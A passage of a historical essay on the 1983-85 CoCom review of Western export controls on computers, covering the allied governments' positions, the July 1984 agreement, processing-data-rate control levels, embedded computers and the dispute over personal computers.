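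Britain still had a veto over the computer entry, and British manufacturers had told the government that they would rather keep the existing entry, unsatisfactory as it was, than accept the American proposals on hardware and software. The existing entry would stay in force if the talks failed, so a British refusal was credible, at least as far as the industry was concerned.

The British government also tried to meet American concerns by strengthening its enforcement of export controls. In July officials proposed up to about thirty more staff, at a cost of some £300,000 a year. They wanted to stop illegal exports for Britain's own sake and to show the United States that Britain took the problem seriously. Sir Robert Armstrong, the Cabinet Secretary, told Thatcher that this was arguably the least Britain should be prepared to do. She and her senior ministers accepted the plan in August, although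 the Treasury wanted existing budgets to cover the cost.

### What each government wanted

The second round began in September 1983. By then, the computer item was a subject in itself for Thatcher. *COCOM List Review*, a minute from her trade and industry secretary, Parkinson, ran to 20 pages with its supporting documents. The governments did not publish the performance levels they proposed. The best-known disagreement over a level concerned small computers. American defence officials wanted to require export licences for most new 16-bit personal computers, while some allies wanted controls to start at 32 bits.

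The United States had the most ambitious security aims. Its officials argued that small computers were increasingly useful for battlefield communications and for designing and aiming weapons. Defence officials also believed that the Soviet Union could neither make advanced machines nor copy Western ones well, so an embargo on large shipments would work even if smugglers got some machines through. Seib and Lachica reported these arguments, along with the doubts of senior Commerce Department officials, in *U.S. Argues for Curb on Western Exports Of Personal Computers* (1984).

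The Americans wanted to keep a strategic product on the list until the Soviet Union had developed the technology. France wanted Western firms to be free to sell a product once a newer generation had replaced it on the market. Drozdiak (1984), in *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports*, describes this as one of the main disputes of the review.

The American rule had some support in the third strategic criterion, which covered goods that the communist countries lacked and could not soon produce. Under the American rule, old Western computers would stay under embargo for years if the Soviet computer industry developed slowly. The French rule would tie the embargo to progress in the West, where a new generation of computers appeared every few years. The choice between these rules could therefore matter as much for computers as the numerical limit itself.

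France also had a state-owned electronics industry that could sell to Eastern Europe. French diplomats credited their country with the final compromise on computers.

West Germany had the most trade at stake. According to incomplete American figures for the first seven months of 1982, the Soviet Union ordered $787 million of machinery from West Germany, $190 million from Italy, $86 million from France, $50 million from Britain and $35 million from the United States. The West German government also regarded trade as a way to ease tensions with the East, and thought Washington owed its allies some accommodation because they had accepted new American missiles on their soil despite Soviet anger. In August 1984 the economics minister, Martin Bangemann, said Bonn "will not tolerate" any further tightening of controls on trade with the East.

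Britain sold much less to the Soviet Union and had more to lose in its relations with Washington. Its trade minister, Paul Channon, wanted a list as short and precise as security allowed. He told parliament in April 1984 that Britain agreed with the United States about controlling strategically sensitive computers, but did not share all the American assessments of low-powered computers or of the wide range of goods that now contained microprocessors.

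Japan was also on the liberal side. *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, a survey from the late 1970s, found virtually no debate in Japan about transferring technology to communist countries, although the subject was controversial in the United States. Trade with the East mattered more to Japan and Western Europe than to the United States. Japan later protested secretly to the United States about its disclosure of CoCom information.

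At least after the agreement, the Dutch government was divided over whether to protest in Washington about American export legislation. Frits Bolkestein, responsible for foreign trade, wanted to protest, while his colleague at the foreign ministry, Wim van Eekelen, thought relations were too delicate for a quarrel. The government often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what a proposed embargo would cover and asked industry for advice, according to an article from the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* translated in the US government's *West Europe Report* (JPRS, 1984).

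Philips was its leading adviser on computers and telephone exchanges. The company made 28 per cent of its sales in the United States and Canada and avoided offering embargoed goods in the East, so it had a good reason of its own not to encourage a confrontation.

### The charge of trade advantage

Some Europeans suspected that the Americans were using the embargo to help their own companies. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine* called the growing American restrictions "technology protectionism". In the British parliament, the Liberal MP Paddy Ashdown made this case in the most detail, in a debate on 13 April 1984 (Hansard, 1984).

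Ashdown's best example was Plasma Technology, a British firm that had tried to sell equipment to China. One of its directors had written to him that the firm lost a £1 million order because it could not get an export licence, and that an American-owned company, Plasmatherm, won the contract with the same equipment. Ashdown also said that the Americans wanted to block exports of System X, a British telephone exchange, while a subsidiary of the American company ITT had sold China four production lines for telecommunications chips.

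The rest of his evidence was totals for trade and sales. American high-technology trade with Hungary had grown from £12 million in 1980 to £26 million in 1982, and with China from £71 million in 1981 to £500 million in 1984. An agency in Yugoslavia had sold 30,000 of Digital Equipment's PDP-11 computers.

These totals are weak evidence for his charge because they do not show how much of the trade was in embargoed goods, or how many of the sales a British firm could have made. Yugoslavia was not a member of the Warsaw Pact, and the PDP-11 was by then an old design.

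Channon answered that CoCom worked by unanimity, which he called an essential safeguard because CoCom could not adopt or change a policy against a member's wishes. He also argued that the controls affected little trade. In 1982 Britain exported about £1 billion of goods to the embargoed countries. CoCom controlled only £45 million of these goods, and Britain licensed £38 million of them at national discretion. The remaining £7 million, or 0.7 per cent of all exports to those countries, had to go through CoCom's procedures.

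These figures cover only completed exports, so they leave out orders that British firms lost or never tried to win. Plasma Technology's lost order alone was worth a seventh of the £7 million. Channon promised to deal with that case if he had time, but the debate ended before he reached it.

He was right about unanimity as far as the list was concerned, since the United States could not add an item without Britain's consent. But the United States could also block Britain from removing an item or selling one by exception, and Britain had to weigh any veto of its own against its wider interests in Washington.

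The embargo also appears to have hurt American firms. In 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union placed an average of $1,360.5 million in Western machinery orders every six months, of which American firms won $208 million. In the second half of 1980, after the sanctions over Afghanistan, they won $0.5 million of $1,452.9 million. Seib and Lachica noted that American companies were further into the personal computer market than any in Europe or Japan, so the controls Washington wanted on those machines would affect them most.

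In an August 1984 interview, Franz Blankart, a senior official from Switzerland, which was outside CoCom, responded to the charge that the United States was using export controls to hamper foreign competitors. He said he had no specific indication of this, and pointed out that American businesses complained that their own stricter rules put them at a disadvantage. The interview is also in the JPRS collection.

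Despite this evidence, American firms had a commercial reason to support strict rules, even if their government's reasons were military. They had already lost most of their Soviet business because of their own government's sanctions, and they stood to benefit if CoCom stopped European firms from taking it over. A tighter common list would at least have made the competition more equal.

The charge is strongest in the case of China. A CoCom diplomat told *NRC Handelsblad* that the United States asked for more exceptions for China than for the Soviet Union, and Bolkestein insisted that the list apply fully to China too. The United States had political reasons to treat China more leniently, but its policy also favoured a market where American exports were growing fast.

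Secrecy made the suspicion worse. In May 1984 Ashdown asked whether British representatives at CoCom gave other governments unpublished information about British companies, and Channon answered only "No" (Hansard 1984, 10 May).

### Old rules during the talks

The 1976 computer entry stayed in force while the governments argued. American defence officials complained that it had been written for large, fast machines and did not restrict powerful new personal computers. European exporters complained that it restricted ordinary equipment with no strategic value.

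In May 1984 Michael Hambly, who ran a small British export company, shipped 20 video monitors and eight Commodore disk drives to a customer in Belgium, itself a CoCom member. British customs officers stopped the consignment. The monitors did not need a licence, but the disk drives did, because they came under a general description of specialised parts, even though the British export order did not mention disk drives.

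Hambly got his licence in five working days, but customs did not release the drives until 13 June, and he was sure he had lost the customer. Channon mostly blamed the shipping agents, who had described the goods wrongly, but he also conceded that the rules were out of date. He told the Commons on 27 July that Britain could not correct them alone, because every CoCom member had to agree to any change (Hansard, 1984).

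Unanimity thus let each government block a new rule it opposed, but none could change an existing rule without the others' agreement. With each year of delay, more of the European exporters' new machines exceeded the 1976 limits. Delay also left software and the newest small machines poorly covered, which was a problem for the Americans. A stalemate like that of 1978 was therefore becoming more harmful to both sides.

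### The agreement of 12 July 1984

American officials had hoped for a decision on personal computers in the spring of 1984, but the talks continued into the summer. On 4 July Ashdown asked Channon to keep British industry informed, saying that the Pentagon gave American companies regular briefing papers. According to Hansard (1984), Channon said that talks were still under way and that he was reluctant to reveal exactly what Britain hoped to achieve, because this would disclose too much of its negotiating position.

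Two weeks before the deadline, the fifteen delegations had still not agreed. A diplomat who took part told *NRC Handelsblad* that the Americans then reduced their demands after President Reagan intervened personally. The diplomat said that not reaching an agreement would itself have been a failure, which the Americans wanted to prevent "by all means".

French diplomats credited France with finding the compromise, but added that the Reagan administration did not want a conflict with Europe during the presidential election campaign. Drozdiak also reported that the administration was reluctant to start another quarrel before November. These accounts rely largely on unnamed European officials, who had an interest in portraying the result as an American retreat. The election is still a plausible reason for the late change, because the issues in dispute had hardly changed in a year.

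The members reached agreement on computers, software and telephone switching on 12 July, a date Channon later confirmed in Hansard. Mann summarised the outcome as looser controls on mainframes and personal computers and tighter ones on superminis and software. The Americans made concessions on ordinary machines and received new controls in return, an exchange close to the one that had failed in 1978.

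The Americans also obtained an embargo on advanced telephone exchanges until 1988. The list of banned goods grew considerably. The committee became more active, and diplomats in Paris who represented their countries at CoCom alongside other duties had to spend more time on it.

The Europeans won the release of the slowest computers from export controls. Two weeks later, several European makers of small computers were already assessing the Eastern market, although few expected large sales immediately (Calonius and Karlin, 1984, *Relaxed Rules for Computer Exports Spur Interest in Soviet-Bloc Markets*).

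European officials also believed they had won the argument over when a product should leave the list. According to Drozdiak, the Americans accepted the French position that this should depend on newer products reaching the market. The telephone embargo partly fits that account, since its end date did not depend on Soviet progress. But each removal still needed a unanimous decision, so a government that did not consider a product obsolete could block its removal.

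*Computer trade*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial of 23 July 1984, judged the new standards less restrictive than the Reagan administration had wanted and less liberal than Europe and Japan had wanted. The British government was more enthusiastic. Channon told parliament that most people considered the outcome "a considerable success for the United Kingdom". The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, subtitled his minute on the subject "Successful Conclusion of List review" (Howe, *COCOM*).

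Ministers had reason to praise a deal they had just made, and not all of British industry agreed with them. In December an MP told Channon that leaders of the software industry were seriously concerned about their exports. Channon replied that the agreement was a package and, in general, in the overall British interest (Hansard 1984, 19 December). This claim was more modest than the one he had made in July, and probably fairer. Britain had gained on low-powered computers, where it had disagreed most openly with the Americans, and had accepted new restrictions on software in return.

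Some Europeans had expected an agreement on the list to persuade Washington to set aside its claims to control re-exports from Europe, at least for a time. Instead, observers feared the Pentagon would revive the issue after the election because the United States had conceded so much in July.

### From agreement to rules

The allies still had to turn the July agreement into a detailed technical list. A diplomat told *NRC Handelsblad* that this work had not caused political difficulties in earlier reviews, but governments were already disagreeing about what they had accepted. French diplomats thought the Americans wanted to apply the spirit of the agreement, whereas France and the Netherlands held that following the letter was enough.

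The members finally approved the details for computers, software and switching on 1 January 1985, and those for the other items on 1 February, according to Hansard (1985). The United States had published its own version of the computer rules on 31 December. Britain planned to bring all its changes into force together in March. The process had taken more than two years.

By then the government was facing complaints about how it had consulted industry. It had held its discussions with the Computer Services Association under official secrecy, and it did not meet the British Computer Society until 25 January 1985. Czechoslovakia had also raised the issue of CoCom's controls under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that governed most world trade. Channon replied that the treaty allowed its members to restrict trade for national security. He said on 6 February 1985 that all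 CoCom's members had just agreed to the lists and that he saw no reason to renegotiate them (Hansard, 1985).

For later reviews, CoCom's members divided the list into four segments and planned to review one at a time, normally from one June to the next, instead of reopening the whole list every three or four years. A dispute over computers would therefore no longer have to hold up a review of the entire list. Hansard (15 March 1985) places computers and software in the second segment, with electronic communications equipment.

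## Control levels agreed for mainframes and minicomputers

The agreement of July 1984 sorted general-purpose computers into four groups, mainly by processing data rate (PDR). It removed the slowest group from the embargo, while sales of the fastest still required the consent of every CoCom member. Most well-known machines of the period moved into a less restricted group. The negotiators also added non-numerical conditions, which officials soon found harder to apply than the numerical limits.

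### The four levels

The American version of the rules took effect on 1 January 1985. *Briefing Materials on U.S. Export Controls* (1985), a guide for companies by the Washington law firm Arnold & Porter, sets out the levels and compares the old and new treatment of ten computers. The table combines these with the memory limit Lachica reported and the procedures Mann described.

| PDR, in millions of bits per second | Treatment | What the exporter needed | Machines in this group |
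|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2, with no more than 1.15 million bits of memory | Decontrolled | No strategic licence | The simplest home computers (before: national discretion) |
| 2 to 28 | National discretion | A licence from its own government, which reported sales to CoCom every month | IBM 4331 (before: CoCom review) |
| 28 to 48 | Favourable consideration | A national licence after a 30-day CoCom review, with approval presumed | VAX-11/750 and Control Data 730 (before: general exception) |
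| Above 48 | General exception | The consent of all fifteen members | VAX-11/780 (before: general exception) |

Mann's report mentioned national discretion only for machines between 5 and 15 million and left unclear how those from 2 to 5 million and from 15 to 28 million were treated. According to Arnold & Porter, the whole range from 2 to 28 million fell under Advisory Note 9, one of the notes attached to the computer entry in the US regulations. An American exporter of a machine in this range needed prior approval from the Commerce Department, which only had to report the sale to CoCom. Advisory Note 12 covered the range from 28 to 48 million.

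The firm presented these levels as general rules under the American interpretation and warned that other factors could also matter. Mann's narrower band may therefore reflect extra conditions on parts of the range. Memory was one such factor at the bottom of the scale, with a limit of about 144 kilobytes.

The highest level, 48 million, was 50 percent above the 32 million ceiling that President Nixon had approved in 1974 for the upper tier of sales. Nine of the ten computers in Arnold & Porter's comparison moved one step towards freer treatment. Two home computers left the embargo, four machines moved from CoCom review to national discretion, and three moved from general exception to CoCom review. The VAX-11/780 stayed in the same group.

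The two VAX models show how much the 48 million limit could matter. Datapro's *DEC VAX-11 Systems* (1987) rated the VAX-11/750, which Digital Equipment introduced in October 1980, at 0.65 times the performance of the 780. If their PDRs had the same ratio and speed alone decided their treatment, the 780's PDR must have been between 48 and about 74 million, and the 750's between 31 and 48 million. A buyer could then expect an answer in 30 days for a 750, while the sale of a 780 depended on fifteen governments.

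Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer* gives the 780's speed as one million instructions per second. At the ratio Tech Monitor used for a later 32-bit processor, its PDR would be roughly 32 million, well below the general exception level. Either the conversion does not fit the VAX, or its memory, disks or other features put it in the strictest group.

### Mainframes and superminis

The ten machines only partly support Mann's summary that the accord loosened the rules for mainframes (the large central computers of banks and government offices) and tightened them for superminis. The IBM 4331 and the Control Data 730, both mainframes, moved into a freer group, but two superminis, the VAX-11/750 and Data General's MV/4000, did too. The VAX-11/780 already needed a general exception, so the accord could not put it in a stricter group.

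A PDR limit also applies equally to a mainframe and a supermini of the same speed, and the two kinds of machine had come to overlap. The VAX-11/780 cost between $120,000 and $160,000, and according to the Computer History Museum the VAX line rivalled much more expensive mainframes. A limit of 48 million could therefore release the slower mainframes while still restricting the VAX-11/780, the best-known supermini.

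The rest of the difference was in conditions other than speed. Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* give the detailed wording, although the 1988 edition is later than the accord and some of its limits are higher. One provision covered computers that were built for rougher conditions than a normal office and were easy to use in mobile tactical military systems because of their size, weight, power consumption or reliability. It could therefore cover a small computer but was unlikely to cover a room-sized mainframe of the same speed.

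The Hong Kong regulations also listed functions that made a complete computer subject to control, however slow it was. They included signal processing, image enhancement, local area networks, the simultaneous processing of several streams of data, and fault tolerance, which is the ability to keep working correctly after any component fails. Starting one instruction before finishing the last did not alone count as processing several streams, nor did pairing a computer with an idle one that could take over from it count as fault tolerance.

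The United States had tried and failed to add signal processing to the list in 1978. The Hong Kong regulations also define an "equivalent multiply rate", the maximum number of multiplications a machine could perform per second. The calculation adds up the rates of all units that multiply at the same time, and ignores interruptions and pipeline fill time. By 1988 at the latest, the rules contained a measure suited to array processors, which the PDR measured poorly.

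The stricter treatment of smaller computers was consistent with the American argument about their battlefield uses, since a supermini offered a mainframe's power in a cheaper and more portable form. European exporters wanted the easing of mainframe controls, which also fitted the French view of when a product should leave the list.

It probably also helped that a buyer could not easily move a mainframe in secret. The American safeguards of 1974 relied on site visits by the seller's staff, which were a better check on a machine that needed its own room than on one that a few people could load onto a lorry.

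The accord therefore tightened controls only in a limited sense. It made some superminis easier to sell and left the VAX-11/780 under the same formal procedure as before, but it added conditions on design and function that were more likely to apply to a supermini than to a mainframe. For machines above 48 million, the outcome also depended on how strictly governments used their vetoes, and the American departments disagreed about that.

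### The "red line" at 48 million

In the summer of 1984, Defense Department officials briefing the press on the accord called the 48-million level a "red line" above which the members had effectively banned mainframe sales to the Soviet bloc. Commerce Department officials rejected this description in January 1985. One told Mann that no red line existed and that CoCom had explicitly refused the idea during the negotiations. They described the level as an informal threshold at which members would examine a sale more closely.

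Both departments agreed that a sale above the level needed a general exception, but they differed over what a seller could expect. The exception procedure allowed a sale as soon as every member agreed to it, whereas a true ban would block all such sales until the members changed the rule.

CoCom's record gives some support to each side. It refused few requests for exceptions in the 1970s, so needing one was far from a ban. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the members began generally refusing exceptions for the Soviet Union, and as long as they kept to that practice, the 48 million limit was nearly a ban for a buyer in Moscow. A civilian buyer in Budapest had a better chance of an exception because the allies had not agreed to the same policy for Eastern Europe.

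The officials were also unsure about the 30-day review for the next group down, from 28 to 48 million. According to the Defense Department, a single objection would still stop a sale. Dan Hoydysh, who was responsible for scientific and electronic equipment in the Commerce Department's export office, did not know on what grounds a member could object, or whether an objection amounted to a veto. His superior, William Archey, thought a member would have to allege that the buyer was really military.

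This uncertainty affected machines that the accord had supposedly made easier to sell, such as the VAX-11/750. If the Defense Department was right, the seller gained a deadline and a presumption of approval, but any one government could still refuse. If Archey was right, a member could refuse only for a reason that concerned the buyer, so a seller with a plainly civilian customer could be fairly confident of approval.

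### Computers built into other equipment

By the 1980s, many instruments and industrial machines contained computers, and a government could control the whole product because of the computer inside it. The accord freed many of these products. Lachica reported that the United States decontrolled "embedded" computers with a PDR below 28 million and "incorporated" computers with a PDR below 5 million, if the product itself did not need a licence. The PDR limit for embedded computers was fourteen times the limit for computers sold on their own.

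The Hong Kong regulations defined an embedded computer as one that nobody could feasibly remove from the equipment or use for other purposes. An incorporated computer was one that someone could feasibly remove or use for other purposes, but that was essential to the operation of the equipment. Both rules were meant to stop a buyer from importing a laboratory instrument to get the computer inside it.

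Suppose two firms make machines for analysing blood samples, each with a computer that has a processing data rate (PDR) of 20 million bits per second. The first firm builds the processor permanently into the circuits of its machine, where it can do nothing else. This computer counts as embedded, and its PDR is below the limit of 28 million, so the firm can export the machine freely. The second firm bolts a standard minicomputer into the cabinet of its machine. This computer counts as incorporated, and its PDR is four times the limit of 5 million, so the firm needs a licence, although a hospital would get the same results from either machine.

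The effect of the definition depended on how licensing officials read the word "feasibly". An engineer with enough time can remove almost any circuit board and find another use for it. If officials counted that as feasible, hardly any computer would qualify as embedded, and the limit for most products would fall from 28 million to 5 million. Hoydysh warned that one interpretation could make the concession an "empty box", because manufacturers did not build their products the way the definition seemed to require.

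Further conditions gave strict officials more grounds for refusal. In the Hong Kong text, an embedded computer was free from control only if its makers had designed it for non-strategic uses and its design or performance restricted it to one application. The second condition largely repeats the definition, so doubt about whether a computer had other uses could count against it twice. The Hong Kong regulations also did not exempt products whose computers performed most of the listed functions, such as signal processing, except for medical imaging equipment.

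The computer also could not be the "principal element" of the product, which the Hong Kong regulations defined as a computer worth more than 35 per cent of the whole product's replacement value. A $36,000 computer would fail this test in a product worth $100,000 but pass in one worth $110,000, where it would make up just under 33 per cent of the value. This condition at least gave officials a number, but the result depended as much on the price of the surrounding equipment as on the importance of the computer.

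Another new term was "user-programmable". Roger Grossel, an industry adviser to the Commerce Department, told Lachica that restrictions on a user's ability to reprogram a computer could reduce the number of machines that qualified for decontrol. In the Hong Kong regulations, equipment was programmable by its user if the user could insert, change or replace programs, for example by loading a new drawing program into a plotter. Rewiring the equipment, setting its controls or entering values, such as the size of a drawing, did not count.

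The condition particularly affected printers, plotters and other peripheral equipment, many of which were free from control under the Hong Kong regulations only if their users could not program them. Manufacturers often stored a device's program in a memory chip, and the regulations treated replacing such a chip as a change to the program, not to the wiring. A strict official could therefore conclude that a printer with a replaceable chip was programmable by its user, even if no ordinary user would ever open the case.

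The drafters had foreseen this problem for microprograms, the elementary instructions inside a processor, and did not count merely loading instructions from the supplier as programming by the user. The definition for ordinary programs contained no such exception.

In 1985 Congress prohibited requiring American exporters to obtain an export licence for a product solely because it contained an embedded microprocessor, if nobody could use or alter that processor to do anything beyond its function in the product. Arnold & Porter found it unclear how many products this would free. The test was close to CoCom's own, and officials still had to decide what a user could alter. The Commerce Department, with the Defense Department's agreement, had already removed controls on many such products, especially scientific instruments and medical equipment.

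Raising the limits was a more practical remedy. By 1988 the limit in the Hong Kong text was 15 million for an incorporated computer and 43 million for an embedded one. The definition still mattered, but reclassifying an embedded computer as incorporated now reduced its limit by a factor of about three, compared with almost six under the accord.

### How the accord became law

The fifteen governments each had to write the accord into national law, and they did so at different speeds.

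The American rules came first and were complicated. John Boidock, who headed the Commerce Department's export office, planned to publish notes explaining them, but thought that many problems would appear only when companies applied for licences. One industry official told Mann that the technical text was much stricter than the Defense Department's briefing had led companies to expect. The official considered the controls unilateral in many ways because the United States was interpreting them unilaterally.

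The Defense Department also gained influence over individual sales. The San Francisco Chronicle's *New Export Rules for Computers* (1985) reports that the department began to review exports to fifteen countries, including Austria and Switzerland, that officials often regarded as sources of illegal shipments to the Warsaw Pact. Previously, only the Commerce and State departments had reviewed these exports. An American firm could therefore find it harder to license a better computer for Austria, even if licensing a modest one for Hungary had become easier.

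The United States changed its rules within four months. Hansard (1985) records that amendments to the controls on software and electronic computers appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 26 April. Arnold & Porter describe one correction from this period, when the Commerce Department repealed a new software rule after complaints and confusion among exporters.

The advisory notes later gained a second use in trade between the allies. The United States required advance approval for computer exports to every country except Canada, but exempted machines worth up to $1,000 going to non-communist countries. A firm therefore often needed a licence to sell an ordinary minicomputer in West Germany.

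In 1985 Congress decided to end the individual licence requirement for less advanced goods going to CoCom countries. It defined these as goods that a member could sell to the East after only notifying the committee. The Commerce Department expected the change to eliminate the need for 15,000 to 25,000 individual licences a year, or 10 to 15 per cent of the total. In September it created a general licence, G-COM, that allowed firms to ship relatively simple computers and certain other goods to these countries without asking first.

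Britain moved more slowly. In December 1984 the MP Roger Stott asked for a parliamentary debate before ministers signed the new rules, and Channon said he had no objection (Hansard 1984). In February 1985 Channon expected the government to make its order towards the end of March and the order to come into force some weeks later (Hansard 1985).

British exporters expected to spend at least three months under the old rules while their American competitors worked under the new ones. During that time, a British firm would still need a licence for a small computer that an American firm could ship without one. In February, the MP Spencer Batiste asked whether licences that needed only British approval were taking longer than before. Channon replied that he had no average to hand but knew that some applications had taken longer (Hansard, 1985). Hong Kong amended its list in 1985, 1987 and 1988.

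### How the United States checked the allies' readings

American companies had long complained that their government interpreted CoCom's rules more strictly than the allies did, and terms such as "embedded" gave governments more room to differ. The Commerce Department planned to watch for such differences in members' monthly reports to CoCom on their sales at national discretion. Archey thought the reports would soon show whether other countries were reading the rules more broadly. He expected governments to need four to eight months to adjust, and said the United States would act if looser readings put its companies at a disadvantage.

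The reports revealed some differences in ratings more readily than others. Suppose one government rated a minicomputer at 27 million and the United States rated it at 30 million. The first government would license the machine on its own authority and report the sale, and American officials could then ask why it had not gone to CoCom. Such cases were likely, because disagreements over the PDR definitions did lead to different ratings for the same computer, as Lawrence found a few years later.

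The monthly figures could reveal a dispute about the 28 million limit for complete computers, but a broad reading of "embedded", the most vaguely defined term in the accord, could easily go unnoticed. A government that considered a built-in computer decontrolled would not require a licence for the product, so it would have no sale to report.

The United States did not have to rely on the reports for goods of American origin, because its regulations also covered re-exports, generally with the same restrictions as direct exports. A West German dealer who wanted to resell a VAX-11/750 to a Hungarian factory therefore needed American permission as well as a West German licence.

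The rule extended to some European products with American parts. If the exporter could not send the part itself to the buyer's country under the standard general licence, American officials asked whether the part was the principal element of the product and whether someone could feasibly use it for another purpose. If both were true, the exporter needed their approval. Otherwise, the exporter needed approval if an American-made version of the whole product would have required a licence. A European manufacturer that used an American processor had to consider the American interpretation of the accord, even if its own government interpreted it more generously.

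## Personal computers

CoCom's 1976 computer entry predated the personal computer. The Apple II and Radio Shack's TRS-80 came out in 1977, the IBM Personal Computer in 1981, and Apple's Macintosh in January 1984, more than a year into the allies' negotiations. The review's most public dispute was over these machines. Many voters had seen a home computer in a shop, while few had an opinion on vanadium or printed circuit boards. Politicians could also argue about home computers without knowing how to calculate a PDR.

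The old rules covered small computers almost by accident. An older version of the entry applied to any digital computer with more than 2,048 bits (256 bytes) of memory that could run different programs without rewiring and choose its next step according to its data. Sinclair's ZX80, a British home computer of 1980, had four times that much memory. According to Hansard, Channon told parliament that a programmable pocket calculator still needed an export licence in April 1984, although customs officers could waive the formalities for a traveller's own calculator.

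An exporter needed a licence for a home computer, but its own government could usually grant one without CoCom's approval. Arnold & Porter list the Commodore 64 and the Apple IIc among the computers that were under this "national discretion" before the accord. Small exporters thought the arrangement was too strict, while the Pentagon thought it was too loose.

Ashdown told the British parliament that the ZX80 had disappeared from sale beyond the duty-free barrier at Heathrow airport, apparently because of American pressure. After returning from Washington in March 1984, the trade and industry secretary said he had told the Americans that it would be counter-productive to control Acorn computers, which were "freely available in almost any high street in Britain".

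### Eight, 16 or 32 bits

By January 1984 the governments were arguing about word length, the number of bits a processor handles at a time. According to Seib and Lachica, the Pentagon wanted to require licences for machines of 16 bits and above, which included the IBM Personal Computer. Some American officials also wanted to restrict 8-bit machines such as the Apple IIe. Some allies thought that 16-bit computers were already too common to control and wanted controls to start at 32-bit machines such as the Macintosh.

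An 8-bit processor can handle whole numbers up to 255 in one step, a 16-bit processor up to 65,535, and a 32-bit processor up to about 4.3 billion. A processor with a shorter word length can still calculate with larger numbers, but it has to split them into pieces, which takes more steps. Word length therefore affects a computer's speed more than the range of problems it can solve.

Word length was a convenient measure because manufacturers advertised it and a customs officer could look it up without calculating anything. But it was ambiguous even for the best-known machines. The IBM Personal Computer's processor calculated with 16 bits but exchanged data with memory 8 bits at a time, so it could count as either an 8-bit or a 16-bit machine. The Macintosh's processor could calculate with 32 bits but exchanged data 16 bits at a time, so it could count as either 16-bit or 32-bit.

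Word length was only loosely related to speed as measured by the PDR formula. For example, two hypothetical desktop computers might both add in 4 microseconds. The first has an 8-bit processor with 24-bit instructions. Like many 8-bit processors of the time, it has no multiplication instruction, so it multiplies by running a short program that takes 150 microseconds. The second has a 16-bit processor with 32-bit instructions and multiplies in 25 microseconds with a single instruction.

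If the exporter counts the short program as the first machine's multiplication time, and its numbers at the minimum of 16 bits, the calculation is:

| | 8-bit machine | 16-bit machine |
|---|---|---|
| Top line, in bits | 0.85 × 24 + 0.15 × 24 + 0.55 × 16 = 32.8 | 0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 32 + 0.55 × 16 = 40.8 |
| Bottom line, in microseconds | 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 150 = 25.9 | 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 25 = 7.15 |
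| PDR, in millions of bits per second | 1.3 | 5.7 |

The 16-bit machine has more than four times the PDR of the 8-bit machine. Its longer instructions raise the numerator by only 24 per cent, and the rest of the difference comes from faster multiplication. An 8-bit processor with its own multiplication instruction, which a few had, would have closed much of the gap. Under the accord, only the 8-bit machine would be slow enough for free export.

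### The military case

Defence officials told Seib and Lachica that American forces had used battlefield computers in Lebanon and Grenada, and planners were considering personal computers for sending classified information. Donald Lasher, a former head of the Army Computer Systems Command, expected personal computers to become much more useful once programmers wrote software to link them into larger systems. David Hanna, the president of the manufacturer Altos, said personal computers were now as powerful as the mainframes of the 1970s.

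According to TIME's *War by Microcomputer*, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, showed a congressional committee how a modified Apple II could direct missile firing and communications. On 23 March 1984 he told British journalists, "We are now using Apple 2 computers to target nuclear weapons," and added that the computers ran standard software.

Three weeks later, Ashdown read these words to parliament from a transcript. He found it frightening that nuclear weapons should depend on what he called virtual toys with eight-year-old technology. Channon did not dispute the quotation but pointed out that senior American officials often expressed views their government had not agreed on.

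Even if Perle was right and the Apple II had a serious military use, the strategic criteria required more. Nobody had designed the machine specially for weapons, and most buyers used it at home, at school or in an office. The Pentagon had a better argument under the third criterion, a critical shortage that the Soviet Union could not soon overcome. But the Soviet Union had been aiming missiles for decades without Apple IIs, and any calculation the machine could do needed little computing power.

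Soviet forces also had some small computers already. Sanger (1985), in *Soviets Seeking To Buy Personal Computers From West*, reported that both superpowers had used microcomputers to simulate and control missile launches. The Defense Department cited this as a reason to keep the controls, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt them. An embargo on Apple IIs could slow such work or make it more expensive, but was unlikely to prevent it.

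### Could governments control goods sold in shops?

Critics asked how the West could control a machine that anyone could buy in a department store and take to Moscow in a suitcase. A senior Pentagon official replied that people could buy marijuana in the park opposite the White House, but that this was no reason to give up controls on heroin. He was concerned about the Soviet Union importing tens of thousands of machines.

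The Pentagon's answer was reasonable where the number of computers mattered. One smuggled computer is enough for an engineer to study its design, and a few dozen might be enough for a missile force, but neither number would equip a whole army or a country's schools. Sanger's report supports the Pentagon on this point. Smugglers had been bringing Western personal computers into the Soviet Union for some time, but the expense prevented large purchases. Soviet scientists were also complaining about their country's faltering efforts to build microcomputers.

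An embargo on bulk sales works only if most of the possible sellers observe it. According to Lachica, CoCom's members agreed to release the simplest computers because firms already made and sold them all over the world. One computer executive told Sanger that trying to stop these computers would be "a waste of everyone's time". Another expected some of the machines his industry hoped to sell to end up with the Soviet military.

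The critics also argued that the controls did more harm than good. Channon told parliament that an overlong list made it harder for officials to concentrate enforcement on essential goods, and that controls on harmless products weakened industry's support for the whole embargo. He also saw no point in denying the Soviet Union equipment it could already get.

Others stressed lost sales. Donald Weadon, who represented dozens of technology companies on export matters, told the San Francisco Chronicle that companies needed strong sales of older products to pay for research on new ones. The New York Times' *Computer Rule Shift* (1985) quotes Lionel Olmer, an under secretary of commerce, as saying the new rules would involve "millions and millions of dollars of volume per month" for American companies and their foreign competitors.

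At least one European manufacturer expected much less at first. Peter Harding, who ran exports for the computer maker Oric, told Calonius and Karlin in July 1984 that about two million microcomputers would be sold in Britain the next year. He said he would be surprised if all of Eastern Europe bought more than 100,000 in the next twelve months. Sales in a market a twentieth the size of Britain's could not have paid for much research, but Harding thought the market might reach a million machines a year within two years. Channon's argument about enforcement was stronger because it did not depend on how many computers the East would buy.

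### Ruggedized machines

Calonius and Karlin reported that CoCom agreed in July 1984 to drop its embargo on most 8-bit and some 16-bit computers and to forbid the sale of 32-bit microcomputers. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the accord distinguished computers by ruggedness as well, freeing "non-rugged" machines of the kind people used at home or in an office and restricting sturdier portable computers that would also work on the road, in a factory or on a battlefield.

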